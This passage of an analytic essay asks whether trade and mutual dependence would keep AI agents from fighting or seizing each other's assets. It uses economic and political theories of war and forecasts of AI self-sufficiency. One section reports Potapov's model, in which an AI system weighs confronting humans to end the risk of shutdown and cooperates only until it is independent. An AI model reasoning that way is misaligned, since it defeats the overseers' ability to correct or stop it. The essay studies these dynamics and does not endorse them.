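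The two results are consistent. Thompson's victims could never become a threat, so the superintelligence would save nothing by destroying them and would lose their output. Destroying a rival, which is a threat, removes the need to keep arming against it. A patient AI agent might therefore tax a weak agent and attack a strong one, if the attack wouldn't wreck what they were fighting over.

### Wealth that can leave

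Thompson's skimming superintelligence holds back because people can leave. In *The Spirit of the Laws*, Montesquieu described a similar restraint on medieval kings, who had imprisoned and tortured Jews to extract their wealth. King John of England had seven of one man's teeth pulled out, one a day, before the man paid him ten thousand marks of silver. According to Montesquieu, Jews then invented letters of exchange, written orders that let a merchant pay in one place and collect in another. Even the richest merchant now had only "invisible effects", which he could send anywhere without leaving a trace. Violent seizures were no longer profitable, and princes had to govern with more moderation than they had intended.

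Here, a smaller prize restrains the attacker. In the opening example, with a fifth of the assets lost in the fight, attacking is worth 62. If the victim could put 31 of its 100 out of reach beforehand, attacking would be worth slightly less than 40, and trading would be the better option.

Montesquieu contrasted land, which belongs to a particular state, with movable goods such as money, company shares, ships and merchandise, which he said belong to the whole world. An AI agent's assets divide in a similar way. Its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a file that it can copy abroad in hours or less. Its money and contracts are records that it may be able to transfer just as fast. Its land, power plants, mines and chip factories stay where they are. Computer chips fall in between, since an agent can ship them, but only slowly and visibly.

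So an agent could escape an attacker more easily than a merchant could, but it would still need chips and electricity wherever it went. A letter of exchange had value only because someone in the other city would honour it. Likewise, a fleeing agent would need a host willing to run it, and a host that knew the agent had no alternative could charge whatever it liked. The agent could also lose access to its money, because whoever keeps the records can freeze an account. And the assets that can escape most easily are probably the least useful to an attacker already as capable as its victim. That attacker would want the power plants and chips, which their owners cannot move in time.

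Spector notes that Montesquieu thought commerce could keep a moderate state from becoming despotic but could not make a despotic one moderate. His example was Russia, which he believed wanted to give up despotism but could not, because trade needs currency exchange and exchange went against all of its laws. A ruler that already controls every route out has no capital flight to fear. Similarly, the threat of capital flight would not restrain an AI agent that controlled the networks or most of the world's chips, and others would most need protection from such an agent.

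### Whether conquest pays

The calculation at the start of this section depends heavily on how much of the assets' value survives capture. Angell thought very little of a modern economy's value would survive. Later writers added that people in developed countries are nationalists who resist occupation, so a conqueror spends more on holding the country than it gains from it.

Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay* (1996) examined whether conquerors can profit from industrial societies. He studied Germany's occupation of Belgium and northern France in the First World War and of most of Europe in the Second, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr district between the wars, the Japanese empire, and the Soviet Union's economic relations with Eastern Europe. He concluded that ruthless invaders can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and compelling people to collaborate. Development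 may even make this easier, because it gives occupiers more ways to pressure people and gives people more reason to comply. Conquest failed to pay when the occupier lacked the will, put strategic aims ahead of profit, took territory that was too poor, or did not hold it long enough. He considered it conservative to value a conquered country, economically, at half as much as a committed ally.

Danchev, in *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of the book, asked whether conquest paid in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. Perhaps it did not, but none of these was the kind of industrial society Liberman had in mind, and Liberman himself had found that poor territories did not repay their conquerors. The political scientist Stephen Brooks raised a more serious challenge, arguing that multinational companies now spread production over so many countries that a conqueror of any one would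 capture only fragments of it. If an invader seizes a factory that assembles parts from ten countries, it gains little when the other nine refuse to supply it.

Even if Liberman is right that conquest can be profitable, trade may be more profitable. Suppose that half the value of the assets in the opening example survives, in line with his estimate. Attacking is then worth 0.9 × 50 − 10 = 35, but trade is worth 40. An agent would attack only if it traded less with its victim, or if more of the assets' value survived.

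More of the prize might survive when the victim is an AI agent. Inhabitants cause much of a conqueror's losses in an occupied country by hiding goods, working slowly, emigrating or shooting at soldiers. Chips in a data centre cannot resist in these ways. Once in control, the attacker can erase the old software and run copies of itself, and it needs no collaborators except people to keep the power on, if its own robots cannot. Breaking in over a network might damage almost nothing. If a break-in cost 1 and left everything intact, the same nine in ten chance would make it worth 89, although the owner might notice and take the machines back.

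Brooks's argument does apply to chip factories, which depend on specialised machines, parts and chemicals from many suppliers. An attacker that captured one and lost its suppliers would soon be unable to run it. A data centre depends less on suppliers, since its chips will run for years without new deliveries as long as it has electricity.

The defender may also be able to destroy what it is about to lose. Occupied peoples seldom want to burn down their own towns, because they have to keep living in them. An agent whose copies are safe elsewhere doesn't have that reason to hold back, so its threat to wreck its own chips would be fairly believable. It might build them to stop working without a secret key, or place explosives in its power plants. To deter an attack in the opening example, it would have to be able to destroy 45 of its 100 in assets before it lost control of them. Attacking would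 then be worth 39.5, half a point less than trade.

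## How self-sufficient AI agents could become

In the running comparison of attack with trade, the stronger agent held back only when trade was worth more to it than attack. An agent that could make whatever its partner sold, at no extra cost, would lose nothing by ending the trade. Self-sufficiency can be partial. An AI agent might do without people but still need other AI agents, or need no other agent but rely on people to repair its power lines. It might also make nearly everything it uses and buy a single chemical from outside. AI agents have a direct reason to keep the peace among themselves only if they depend on one another, though shared dependence on people could restrain them if a war would kill the people they all need.

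### Doing without people

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed calling an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips, the power stations, and the robots that build and repair them. AI systems clever enough to run all of this would still not be self-sufficient if people were doing the repairs.

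AI systems would need constant maintenance just to keep running. To multiply, they could at first compress themselves into smaller models that need fewer chips. Eventually they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and build data centres and power plants. As good sources of energy and materials ran out, they would need new science to find others. Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. She expected companies to automate their supply chains within a couple of years of AI becoming able to do the work, because automated production would be faster and cheaper.

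In the published debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave forecasts decades apart. Lee's median was 50 years, with less than a 10 per cent chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years and a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it would never come. He had once watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university and written that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company that ran them was far bigger, but the robots were still not widespread. Robots also have to be durable, because a person is cheaper than a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week. Lee expects machines to do 99 per cent of many jobs and people to do the rest, and those people would have to be on site, for example at a particular mine in Chile or up a particular telephone pole.

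Lee also doubted that AI systems would have the necessary knowledge. He thought that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about their machines that are hard to write down. Cotra replied that companies will profit by training AI on these skills, and that more capable systems would learn the rest by trial and error. Lee's thought experiment may fit a conflict between AI agents better than it fits a plague, because an agent that stops selling chips to a rival keeps its know-how, and the rival has only textbooks to learn from.

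*Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) divides independence from people into stages. An industry reaches adequacy when its machines could produce at least something with no people. It reaches parity when losing the AI systems would hurt output more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. An agent at adequacy could survive a war that killed its human workers, but its production would collapse. It would lose some output from their deaths at any stage before supremacy. The need for people might therefore restrain AI agents for some time after they passed Cotra's original test.

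The newest forecasts mostly concern research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's finding that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI is probably the main cause of the current pace. Days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that AI would probably outperform a team of the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027. Forecasts for the whole economy differ more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027.

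Robots are one reason factories may lag behind research. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. If robots that could do most manual work created huge demand at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI systems. At 10 million a year, manufacturers could build that many robots within several years, even without robots that build robots. Lee's forecast therefore depends more on his doubts about repair and clumsy hands than on how many robots factories can make.

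If AI can do the work, building the supply chains it would need to be self-sufficient looks more likely to take years than decades. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, uses government tables of what 402 American industries buy from one another to work out how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested all its output. With the production methods of 2017, output would double about once a year. Starting from today's factories, however, total production would take several years to double, because there are few capable robots and few machine tools for making more. The argument for early self-sufficiency therefore does not require a superintelligence to duplicate global supply chains overnight, which Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, criticizes forecasters for treating as possible.

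Binder adds that the automated economy would need nothing from outside, but his calculation treats that economy as a single whole. Its chip factories would still buy machine tools, and the makers of machine tools would still buy steel. Suppose twenty AI agents each ran about twenty of the 402 industries. Together they would pass Cotra's test, though none could last long alone. Agents that no longer needed people could still need one another as much as firms do today.

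### What an agent would lose without trade

Economists have a standard formula for the share of real income, or purchasing power, that a country would lose if it stopped trading:

1 − λ^(1/ε)

Here λ is the share of an economy's spending that goes on its own products. The trade elasticity, ε, is roughly the percentage by which the ratio of spending on imports to spending on home products falls when imports become 1 per cent more expensive.

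The simplest model behind the formula has one home product, with price *p*, and an ideal mixture of home and imported products, with price *P*. People buy the mixture because it satisfies them more cheaply, so *P* is below *p*. In this model λ = (*P*/*p*)^ε, so *P*/*p* = λ^(1/ε). Without trade, people must pay *p* for the satisfaction that used to cost *P*, and their purchasing power falls to *P*/*p* of what it was. The fraction lost is therefore 1 − λ^(1/ε).

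Economists often set the trade elasticity, ε, at about 4. At that value, an agent that spends 90 per cent of its money on its own products loses 2.6 per cent of its real income when trade stops. Even an agent that spends only half its money on its own products loses just 15.9 per cent.

With an elasticity of 4, the formula understates the loss when an agent cannot replace what it buys, because that value describes ordinary goods and buyers with time to look for alternatives. Suppose an agent's only import is advanced chips, which take 1 per cent of its spending. Losing them would cut its income by a quarter of 1 per cent at an elasticity of 4, but by 63 per cent at an elasticity of 0.01, which describes a buyer with almost no substitute.

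Chips are probably somewhere between these extremes. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that chipmakers use for the most advanced chips, but chipmakers can print larger, less efficient circuits with older machines. Readers of *The AI industrial explosion*, a longer account of the growth calculation, disputed whether chipmaking would hold back an automated economy. Its author doubted that it would, because chip factories make up a small part of the equipment such an economy needs. One reader answered that money may not be able to speed up such a complex industry with such long lead times, and another suggested that the most advanced lithography might be hard to expand quickly while older kinds would be easy. The point about lead times seems stronger, since an agent could badly need a product that makes up only a small share of its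 spending.

An agent cut off from new chips could also keep using its old ones, so at first it would lose growth rather than income. The formula leaves out growth because it compares two fixed levels of income. If the agent's output stayed flat for two years while an initially equal rival doubled its output every year, the rival would end up producing four times as much. So for fast-growing agents, the prospect of even a short interruption could be a strong reason not to fight.

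### Why equally skilled agents might still specialise

Even if every agent were equally good at everything, perhaps because agents can copy one another's knowledge, they would still differ in where they are and what they already own.

Ore and energy are unevenly spread, so location matters, but minerals alone might create little dependence. Mining makes up only about 1 per cent of output. *The AI industrial explosion* estimates that if copper, nickel, lead and zinc became two to three times as hard to extract, with smaller increases for iron and other ores, the economy's growth rate would fall by only about 0.02 a year, from 0.788. Aluminium can also replace copper in a motor if the motor is about 1.3 times as large. The growth estimate is for an economy that turns to poorer ores, but an agent might have no ore at all. One reader calculated that producing today's quantities of gold and silver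 from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. An agent without deposits would do better to buy these metals or use less of them.

Energy is a stronger reason to specialise. Binder expects an economy several times larger than today's to exhaust cheap oil. He also expects that, at current costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one year to double. An agent with plenty of sunny land could sell electricity, or electricity-intensive products such as aluminium, to agents that would otherwise grow more slowly.

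Fixed costs, which stay the same however little a producer makes, give even identical agents a reason to trade. Suppose two agents each need 100 motors and 100 sensors. Setting up a production line for either product takes 200 units of resources, and each item takes 1 more. An agent that makes both products uses 600 units. If one agent makes all the motors and the other all the sensors, each uses only 400, a saving of a third. But if each needs ten times as many of both, specializing reduces each agent's use from 2,400 units to 2,200, a saving of only a twelfth. An economy that doubled every year would grow tenfold in a little over three years. Growth would therefore weaken this reason to trade, unless the cost of setting up a line also rose, as it has with each generation of chip factories.

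Equipment that an agent has already paid for can preserve the arrangement for longer. Suppose the motor maker charges 2 for each motor. The other agent would save 1 on each by making its own, but it would have to spend 200 on a production line, so it has no reason to build one until it needs more than 200 motors. The motor maker can delay that further by cutting its price, because it has already paid for its own line and gains from any price above 1. This advantage may disappear when the line wears out and the motor maker has to decide whether to pay for another.

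The remaining obstacle is time. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes at least six to nine months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Factories also need suppliers, and in China the suppliers, assemblers and customers are close together, which lets them improve their products faster than scattered competitors can. The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing after Japan cut off most of its natural rubber in the Second World War, despite enormous public spending. This suggests that an agent could eventually replace most suppliers, and that the harm it would suffer in the meantime is what restrains it. An agent that foresaw a war could reduce that harm by building its own factories first.

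### Whether independence makes war more likely

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine what might happen if states no longer needed one another. Robots take over mining, farming and manufacturing, and cheap solar power replaces imported fuel. Governments come to see other countries as expendable and assume that those countries see them the same way. Diplomacy through trade becomes less effective, and each side prepares for war. Eventually the states hand their defences to fleets of drones with preset limits, and one violation sets off automatic counterattacks that kill almost everyone.

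In this story, self-sufficiency removes a restraint, but fear and the automatic counterattacks start the war. Two states that don't trade might stay at peace if neither had anything to gain by attacking. If lost trade added about a third to the cost of fighting, as in Thoenig's figure for the Second World War, complete self-sufficiency would cut the total cost of a similar war by only about a quarter.

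Critch and Tsimerman also imagine robotics companies that can run their own mines and factories. Governments feel threatened by these companies, whose employees grow more loyal to them than to their countries. When one company counterattacks against foreign drones without permission, its own government uses force against it. In this scenario, the danger comes partly from how governments react to losing control over the companies, even before the companies have attacked anyone.

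Self-sufficiency could also have the opposite effect, because an agent that doesn't need others has less reason to take what they own. Both effects appear in the running example when the fight destroys three fifths of the victim's assets, so that attacking is worth 26 and trade is worth 40. If the agent becomes self-sufficient, trade is worth nothing to it and it attacks. But if it can also build similar assets for 25, the assets that survive the fight save it only 10 in building costs. Attacking is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, so the agent leaves its neighbour alone even without trade. Attacking stops being worthwhile once building costs less than about 28.

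Whether self-sufficiency brings peace therefore depends on how easily an agent can build what it might otherwise take. Self-sufficiency favours peace when agents want factories or robots, but helps much less when they want land or rich mineral deposits, which nobody can build. An agent in a hurry might also seize a factory to have it sooner, even if building one would take fewer resources. And it might attack a rival it sees as a threat, whatever the rival owns.

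In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) argues that an advanced AI system could avoid much of the competition for resources by leaving Earth. Machines do not need air or farmland, and Mars probably has the materials for heavy industry, including carbon, hydrogen and oxygen. Early bases would import precision parts from Earth and make heavy, simple things locally, then gradually make more for themselves. Potapov thinks this transition could take several decades to a century.

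Potapov builds on a model by Saklakov in which people may shut an AI system down in any period, and the system can end that risk by confronting them, at a one-time loss. Suppose the system values each period of operation at 1 and has a discount factor of 0.95. Operating forever is worth 20. If the chance of a shutdown is 5 per cent a period, going along with people is worth only about 10.3, so the system will confront them if it would lose less than 9.7 by doing so. If moving its industry off Earth reduces that chance to 1 per cent, that threshold falls to 3.2. When people can no longer shut it down, it has nothing to gain by confronting them. If it confronts them early, it loses a great deal, including the parts it still needs from Earth. Potapov concludes that cooperating at first can be its best route to independence.

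However, the damage to the system from a confrontation would probably fall as well, because an independent system has less to lose. Suppose it falls from 12 to 2 while the chance of a shutdown falls from 5 per cent to 1. The system would cooperate at first, since 12 is more than 9.7, and attack later, since 2 is less than 3.2. Potapov's conclusion holds throughout the move to independence only if the risk of a shutdown falls fast enough relative to the damage from a confrontation. He accepts that independence does not make a system benevolent, and that people who feared a later attack might shut it down early.

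His argument is also weaker for relations among AI agents. People and machines could coexist partly because they would want different places, but two AI agents would probably want the same ones. Space is very large, but an economy that kept doubling would use it up quickly. One that began with all the sunlight reaching Earth and doubled its energy use every year would need the Sun's entire output after about 31 years. Agents that want only a fixed amount of energy would never reach this limit, and they are the most likely to become more peaceful as they become independent.

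## Why rational agents fight, and what trade changes

The comparison of attack with trade has so far ignored the victim's option to buy off the attacker. In the running example, where a fight would destroy a fifth of the assets, attacking was worth 62 to the stronger agent and trading only 40. If the victim handed over assets worth 23, peace would be worth 63 to the attacker, and the victim would keep 77 rather than face a fight it had a one in ten chance of winning. Both would be better off than if they fought, so the attacker's strength doesn't by itself explain why they would fight.

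In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when war uses up lives and resources. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand, so a good explanation of war has to show what stops them from agreeing.

### The range of deals that beat war

Suppose agents A and B dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each of them 5. A expects 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55 from a war, so it prefers any share above 55 to fighting. B expects 0.4 × 100 − 5 = 35, so it prefers any division that leaves A with less than 65. Both therefore prefer peace if A gets between 55 and 65, which political scientists call the bargaining range. If the prize is worth 1, A wins with probability *p*, and war costs A *a* and B *b*, the range runs from *p* − *a* to *p* + *b*. This assumes that the agents can divide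 the prize and that neither enjoys gambling for its own sake.

Greater strength moves the range without narrowing it. If A would win nine times out of ten, the range runs from 85 to 95, as wide as before. An essay from IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies conflict, concludes that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not how likely war is.

Now suppose A and B also trade, each gains 10 from it, and war would end it. A still expects 55 from war, but it would accept a share as low as 45, because its gains from trade make up the difference. B would likewise let A have up to 75, so the range widens to between 45 and 75.

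If both agents know all of this and can rely on each other to keep a deal, they settle with or without the trade, because a range of ten points is enough. Trade can affect whether they fight only if something keeps them from finding a deal or trusting it.

### How a deal can fail

The two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose they are dividing something worth 100, and each would lose 5 by fighting. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.75 and B puts A's chance at 0.55, A won't accept less than 70 and B won't concede more than 60, so no division satisfies both. Fearon argued that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so at least one of them must know something the other doesn't, such as the strength of a secret weapon. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason to bluff. If war would also end trade worth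 10 to each side, A will accept 60 and B will concede up to 70, which makes a deal possible even though they still disagree.

A deal can also fail because one side could profit by breaking it. In the running example, the attacker could take the payment of 23 and then attack anyway, because an attack on the remaining 77 would be worth 0.9 × 61.6 − 10, or about 45, and trade is worth only 40. A victim that foresees this has no reason to pay 23. It could instead hand over 31 at once. Like moving 31 out of reach, this would leave too little to be worth attacking, so the attacker would keep the peace without any promise. If the trade were worth 50, a payment of 17 would be enough. Trade therefore reduces the payment needed for a peace that holds without promises, provided the payment doesn't make the attacker much stronger. Fearon traced preventive attacks on rising rivals to the same inability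 to make binding promises.

Finally, the agents may be unable to divide the prize. Fearon accepted this explanation in principle but doubted that it accounts for many wars. Princes used to buy, sell and partition land, the United States bought Alaska, and Mafia families have shared out construction contracts by lottery. A lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.6 would be better for both agents than war. But Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that the loser can still fight, so the lottery works only if both agents can commit to accepting the result.

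### Whether lost trade cancels out

Trade reopened the bargaining range for the disagreeing agents. Gartzke and colleagues thought this would seldom prevent a war, because a side that knows its rival fears losing trade will ask for more. In their example, A and B dispute $100 and each has an even chance of winning a war. War would cost A $20 and B between $0 and $40, with every amount in that range equally likely. Only B knows its own cost. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights.

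Following Gartzke and colleagues, suppose A offers B $30 to avoid a war that would win B $50 on average, before costs. B accepts if war would cost it at least $20. A doesn't know B's cost, and there is a 50% chance that it is lower than that, so they fight half the time. If war would also end trade worth $10 to each side, B would accept $20 in the same cases where it previously accepted $30. A knows this and lowers its offer to $20, so they still fight half the time.

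Polachek and Xiang (2008), in *How Opportunity Costs Decrease the Probability of War*, found an error in this calculation. Without trade, A expects $50 if it offers $30 and $52.50 if it offers $40, because B accepts the higher offer three times out of four. With trade, A's best offer is still $40, and B accepts it even if fighting itself would cost B nothing. The chance of war falls from 25 per cent to zero. Gartzke and colleagues accounted for B's fear of losing trade, which makes A greedier, but overlooked A's own fear, which makes A more careful.

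In general, if A's cost of war is *c* and the two sides' combined gains from trade are *g*, both measured as fractions of the most that war could cost B, the chance of war is (1 − *c* − *g*)/2, or zero if that is negative. Even if B gained $10 from the trade and A gained nothing, A would lower its offer by only $5, and the chance of war would fall to 12.5 per cent.

This answers the claim that lost trade cancels out, at least for this kind of bargaining. It leaves open Morrow's question of whether trade encourages aggressors to start disputes. Suppose A and B already share the $100 equally. Without trade, A can raise its expected payoff from $50 to $52.50 by threatening war and offering B $40. With trade, it can raise its payoff from $60 to $70. Trade makes A's gain from starting a dispute four times as large, though in this example the dispute no longer ends in war. Morrow concluded that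 the net effect is indeterminate in general.

The example also assumes that A would fight if B refused. But war is worth only $30 to A, while dropping its demand and continuing to trade is worth $60. B might well refuse, expecting A to back down, and refusing becomes safer the more the two sides trade.

In Thoenig's model, the leaders choose whichever way of negotiating suits them best, rather than being limited to a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and each has private information about what war would cost. Let *L* be the two sides' combined loss from war, and let *η* measure how much they hide from each other. The chance of a settlement is (*L*/*η*)², up to a maximum of 1. If *L* is half of *η*, they settle a quarter of their disputes. If trade raises *L* to 0.7*η*, they settle about half. The side with more to lose makes larger concessions.

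### Giving up trade to show resolve

Gartzke and colleagues put more weight on trade as a way to show resolve. In their model, B can cut off trade before A makes its offer. If B is ready to fight, it expects to lose the trade anyway and so loses little by cutting it off early, whereas if it intends to give way, it would rather keep the trade. A can therefore tell which kind of rival it faces, and it offers more to one that has cut off trade. The loss must fall on both sides, however, because a rival that harms only itself shows resolve but is then in a worse position to fight.

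Their main historical case is the Agadir crisis of 1911. France sent troops to the Moroccan capital, Germany demanded compensation, and by July war seemed close. France and Britain then began withdrawing money from German banks. A financial crisis followed in September, and in November Germany recognized Morocco as a French protectorate. They interpret the Suez crisis of 1956 the same way. The United States began selling pounds on 5 November, while British and French forces were attacking Egypt, and Britain ordered a ceasefire the next day.

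These cases are weak evidence for signalling. Gartzke and colleagues themselves doubted that the United States would have used force over Suez. If they were right, the sale of pounds can't have taught Britain that the United States was willing to fight. Britain more likely gave way because it could not afford a run on its currency, which is economic coercion. The withdrawals of 1911 hurt Germany too, so it's hard to separate the effect of the information they conveyed from the effect of the harm they did.

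Polachek and Xiang add that the signalling explanation, meant to replace the one based on lost trade, depends on those losses. Cutting off trade shows resolve only if the trade is valuable, so an AI agent that needed nothing from a rival would have to show its resolve in some other way.

### Weapons that peace requires

The bargaining range also shrinks if staying at peace uses up resources. Coe argues in *Economic Origins of War and Peace* that peace sometimes leaves both sides worse off than war would. Suppose, in the example with the prize of 100, that peace requires each agent to spend 8 on weapons that it wouldn't need after a war. A now has to receive at least 63 and B can let it have at most 57, so no division leaves both better off than war. If each also gains 10 from trade, the range reappears, from 53 to 67. So when agents can't agree to disarm, trade can prevent war between them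 even if they have no secrets from each other.

*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) adds trade to Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period contest. In that contest, rivals that settle must arm again, but the winner of an early war need not. In each period, both countries arm, then either divide what is left in proportion to their weapons or fight over it. A war in the first period also ends trade for good.

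Suppose two equal countries each have 100 units of resources in each of two periods and care equally about both periods. If they gain nothing from trade, each spends 50 on weapons every period and consumes 100 in total. If one prepared for war while the other prepared to settle, it would put about 91 into weapons and expect to consume 167, less whatever the war destroyed. Peace holds only if war would destroy more than about 40 per cent of that amount. If trade makes resources worth 19 per cent more to each country, the threshold falls to about 26 per cent. If trade doubles their value, peace holds even if war would destroy nothing.

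Both countries would rather settle than fight a war for which both had prepared, but peace can still fail if either would gain by preparing alone. This is why Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that, when war does limited damage and the countries' products are fairly similar, only an armed peace is possible, and it lasts only if one country is much larger than the other. Countries of equal size gain the most from trade, but they also spend the most on weapons, so each would save the most by eliminating its rival. A small country lacks the resources for a surprise attack, and a large one needs few weapons to keep the peace with it. If war is destructive enough, peace lasts whatever the countries' sizes, and trade determines whether they arm, with neither arming when both gain a great deal from it.

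Two AI agents of similar size running similar software would be close to the worst case, because they would have little to sell each other, would arm heavily, and might be able to capture each other's machines almost undamaged.

Trade also changes how much rivals arm, as Garfinkel and Syropoulos explain in a shorter survey, *Interstate Conflict and International Trade* (2025). A country that buys from its rival has a reason to arm less, because taking the rival's resources makes the rival's exports scarcer and more expensive. In the example above, trade that raised the value of resources by 19 per cent would cut each country's spending on weapons from 50 to 44, and trade that doubled their value would cut it to 33. The incentive reverses when two rivals sell the same goods to someone else, since each then profits if the other produces less. Trade can also help a smaller country more than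 a larger one, and if the smaller country spends much of its gain on weapons, the larger one may do better without trade.

### When advanced AI agents would fight

Clifton applies Fearon's theory to AGIs, AI systems with general abilities at least comparable to a person's. He keeps private information and the inability to make commitments as causes of conflict, and adds miscoordination, in which agents that could have agreed on a peaceful outcome fail to coordinate on one. He sets aside agents that fight because they value the other's suffering, or that would rather punish forever than compromise.

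AI agents might deal with private information much better than governments do. If an agent can prove how strong it is, it may have to, because rivals will take its silence as a sign of weakness. The strongest agent reveals its strength, the next strongest does the same to avoid being mistaken for a weaker one, and so on. This fails if the proof would also expose something dangerous, such as how to build or defeat the agent's weapon.

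Clifton's solution is conditional disclosure, in which an agent reveals its secrets only if the other first commits not to use them against it and to accept an agreement based on them. That agreement could be a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as a war would. The agents could also have copies of themselves inspect one another and report only what the agents need to reach a deal. If agents can both disclose conditionally and bind themselves, there is always some equilibrium without wasteful conflict. They could bind themselves by letting each other inspect copies to check their commitments, or by jointly building a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

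Agents may be able to start a destructive war before they can inspect each other's workings or design a trustworthy successor. Even if an agent could make itself more transparent, its rivals might get ahead while it did so. Clifton also thinks very complex agents might always be hard to inspect, because finding out how willing one is to fight could take a lot of computation to simulate what it would do in many situations.

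A greater ability to commit can also make matters worse. A's threat in the $100 dispute was doubtful because A would have been much better off letting the matter drop than fighting. An agent that could bind itself to fight would make the same threat believable, so it might threaten more often and would sometimes have to follow through.

Commitments can also clash. Suppose the range is again 55 to 65, and each agent must choose its commitment before it knows the other's. A can insist on getting 63, and B can insist that A get no more than 57. If only one insists, the other gives way. If neither insists, they settle at 60, and if both insist, they fight. In the equilibrium where both insist equally often, each does so 60 per cent of the time, so they fight 36 per cent of the time, although neither has private information and both can bind themselves perfectly.

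Suppose war would also destroy trade worth 10 to each agent. If their demands stay the same, each insists on its demand only 20 per cent of the time, and the chance of war falls to 4 per cent. But the prospect of losing trade also widens the bargaining range, which leaves room for bigger demands. If A insists on 69 and B insists that A get no more than 51, which are the same positions within the new range as before, the chance of war is again 36 per cent, and the threat of losing trade has not reduced it. Whether trade reduces the danger of clashing commitments therefore depends on how much agents raise their demands as the range widens.

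Clifton suggests some remedies that don't involve trade. Agents could commit in advance to a further round of bargaining if their first commitments prove incompatible. Designers could also give an agent a surrogate goal, so that it responds to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as it would to a threat against what its owners value. A rival could then get the same concession with the harmless threat, and nobody would lose much if the rival carried it out.

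### Whether such agents would still need trade

Agents that could prove their strength, commit to keeping agreements and avoid making incompatible commitments would not need trade to keep them from fighting. They would still gain from trade, and those gains would affect the terms of any settlement, but they would settle with or without trade.

The weaker side might get very little from such a peace. If A had a 95 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 100, and war would cost each side 5, A would accept no less than 90. If the prize included the land and power plants that B lives on, B could avoid a war and still lose most of what it needs. Equal gains from trade would widen the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, but they wouldn't move its middle, so they would give B no clear claim to a larger share. B would be in a stronger position if A would lose more than B from an end to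 trade.

Trade would be most useful as a restraint while agents can do each other serious harm but can't yet verify each other's strength or make reliable promises. During that time they would probably still depend on others for chips, parts and repairs. But they might become self-sufficient before they can trust each other's promises, because companies have stronger commercial reasons to automate mines and factories than to build agents that a competitor can inspect. If so, neither trade nor dependable agreements would restrain them for a time.

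## What the evidence on trade and war between states shows

States have long faced rivals whose strength they could not verify and whose promises no court would enforce. If trade restrains fighting in those conditions, the history of states should contain some evidence of it.

World totals of trade and conflict provide very little evidence on whether trade restrains war. Trade expanded in the decades before 1914 amid frequent military conflicts, and both trade and conflict collapsed between the world wars. *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade* (2014) notes that wars later became rarer as trade grew, but that too many other things changed for this to show cause and effect. Ito (2025), in *Trade and War, Revisited*, counted smaller clashes as well as wars and found no decline in conflict after the Second World War, and a rise in the 1990s.

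Researchers compare pairs of states, year by year, to see whether those that trade more clash less. Most use a database of militarised disputes, which range from threats, displays of force and uses of force to wars with at least 1,000 military deaths. Fewer than 100 wars between states have reached that level since 1815, too few for reliable statistics, so researchers usually count displays and uses of force too. *Make Trade Not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2008) uses 536,381 yearly observations of pairs between 1950 and 2000. The pair was in a dispute in 2,390 of them and at war in only 453. Most of the evidence is therefore about mobilisations, blockades and border attacks, not attempts to destroy a rival.

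### Trade, distance and size

In the 1990s the political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett reported that pairs of states that traded more relative to the size of their economies had fewer disputes. They measured each pair's dependence by the trade-to-GDP ratio of the less dependent state, which they considered freer to fight. Katherine Barbieri, however, studied the years from 1870 to 1938 and concluded that extensive trade ties made disputes more likely.

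Part of the disagreement came from how researchers measured dependence. Barbieri used the share of each state's total trade that was with the other. By her measure, a country that trades little, but mostly with one neighbour, looks very dependent on that neighbour even if the trade is a tiny part of its economy. Trade relative to income is closer to what Baldwin meant by dependence, although it too ignores whether the country could buy the same goods elsewhere.

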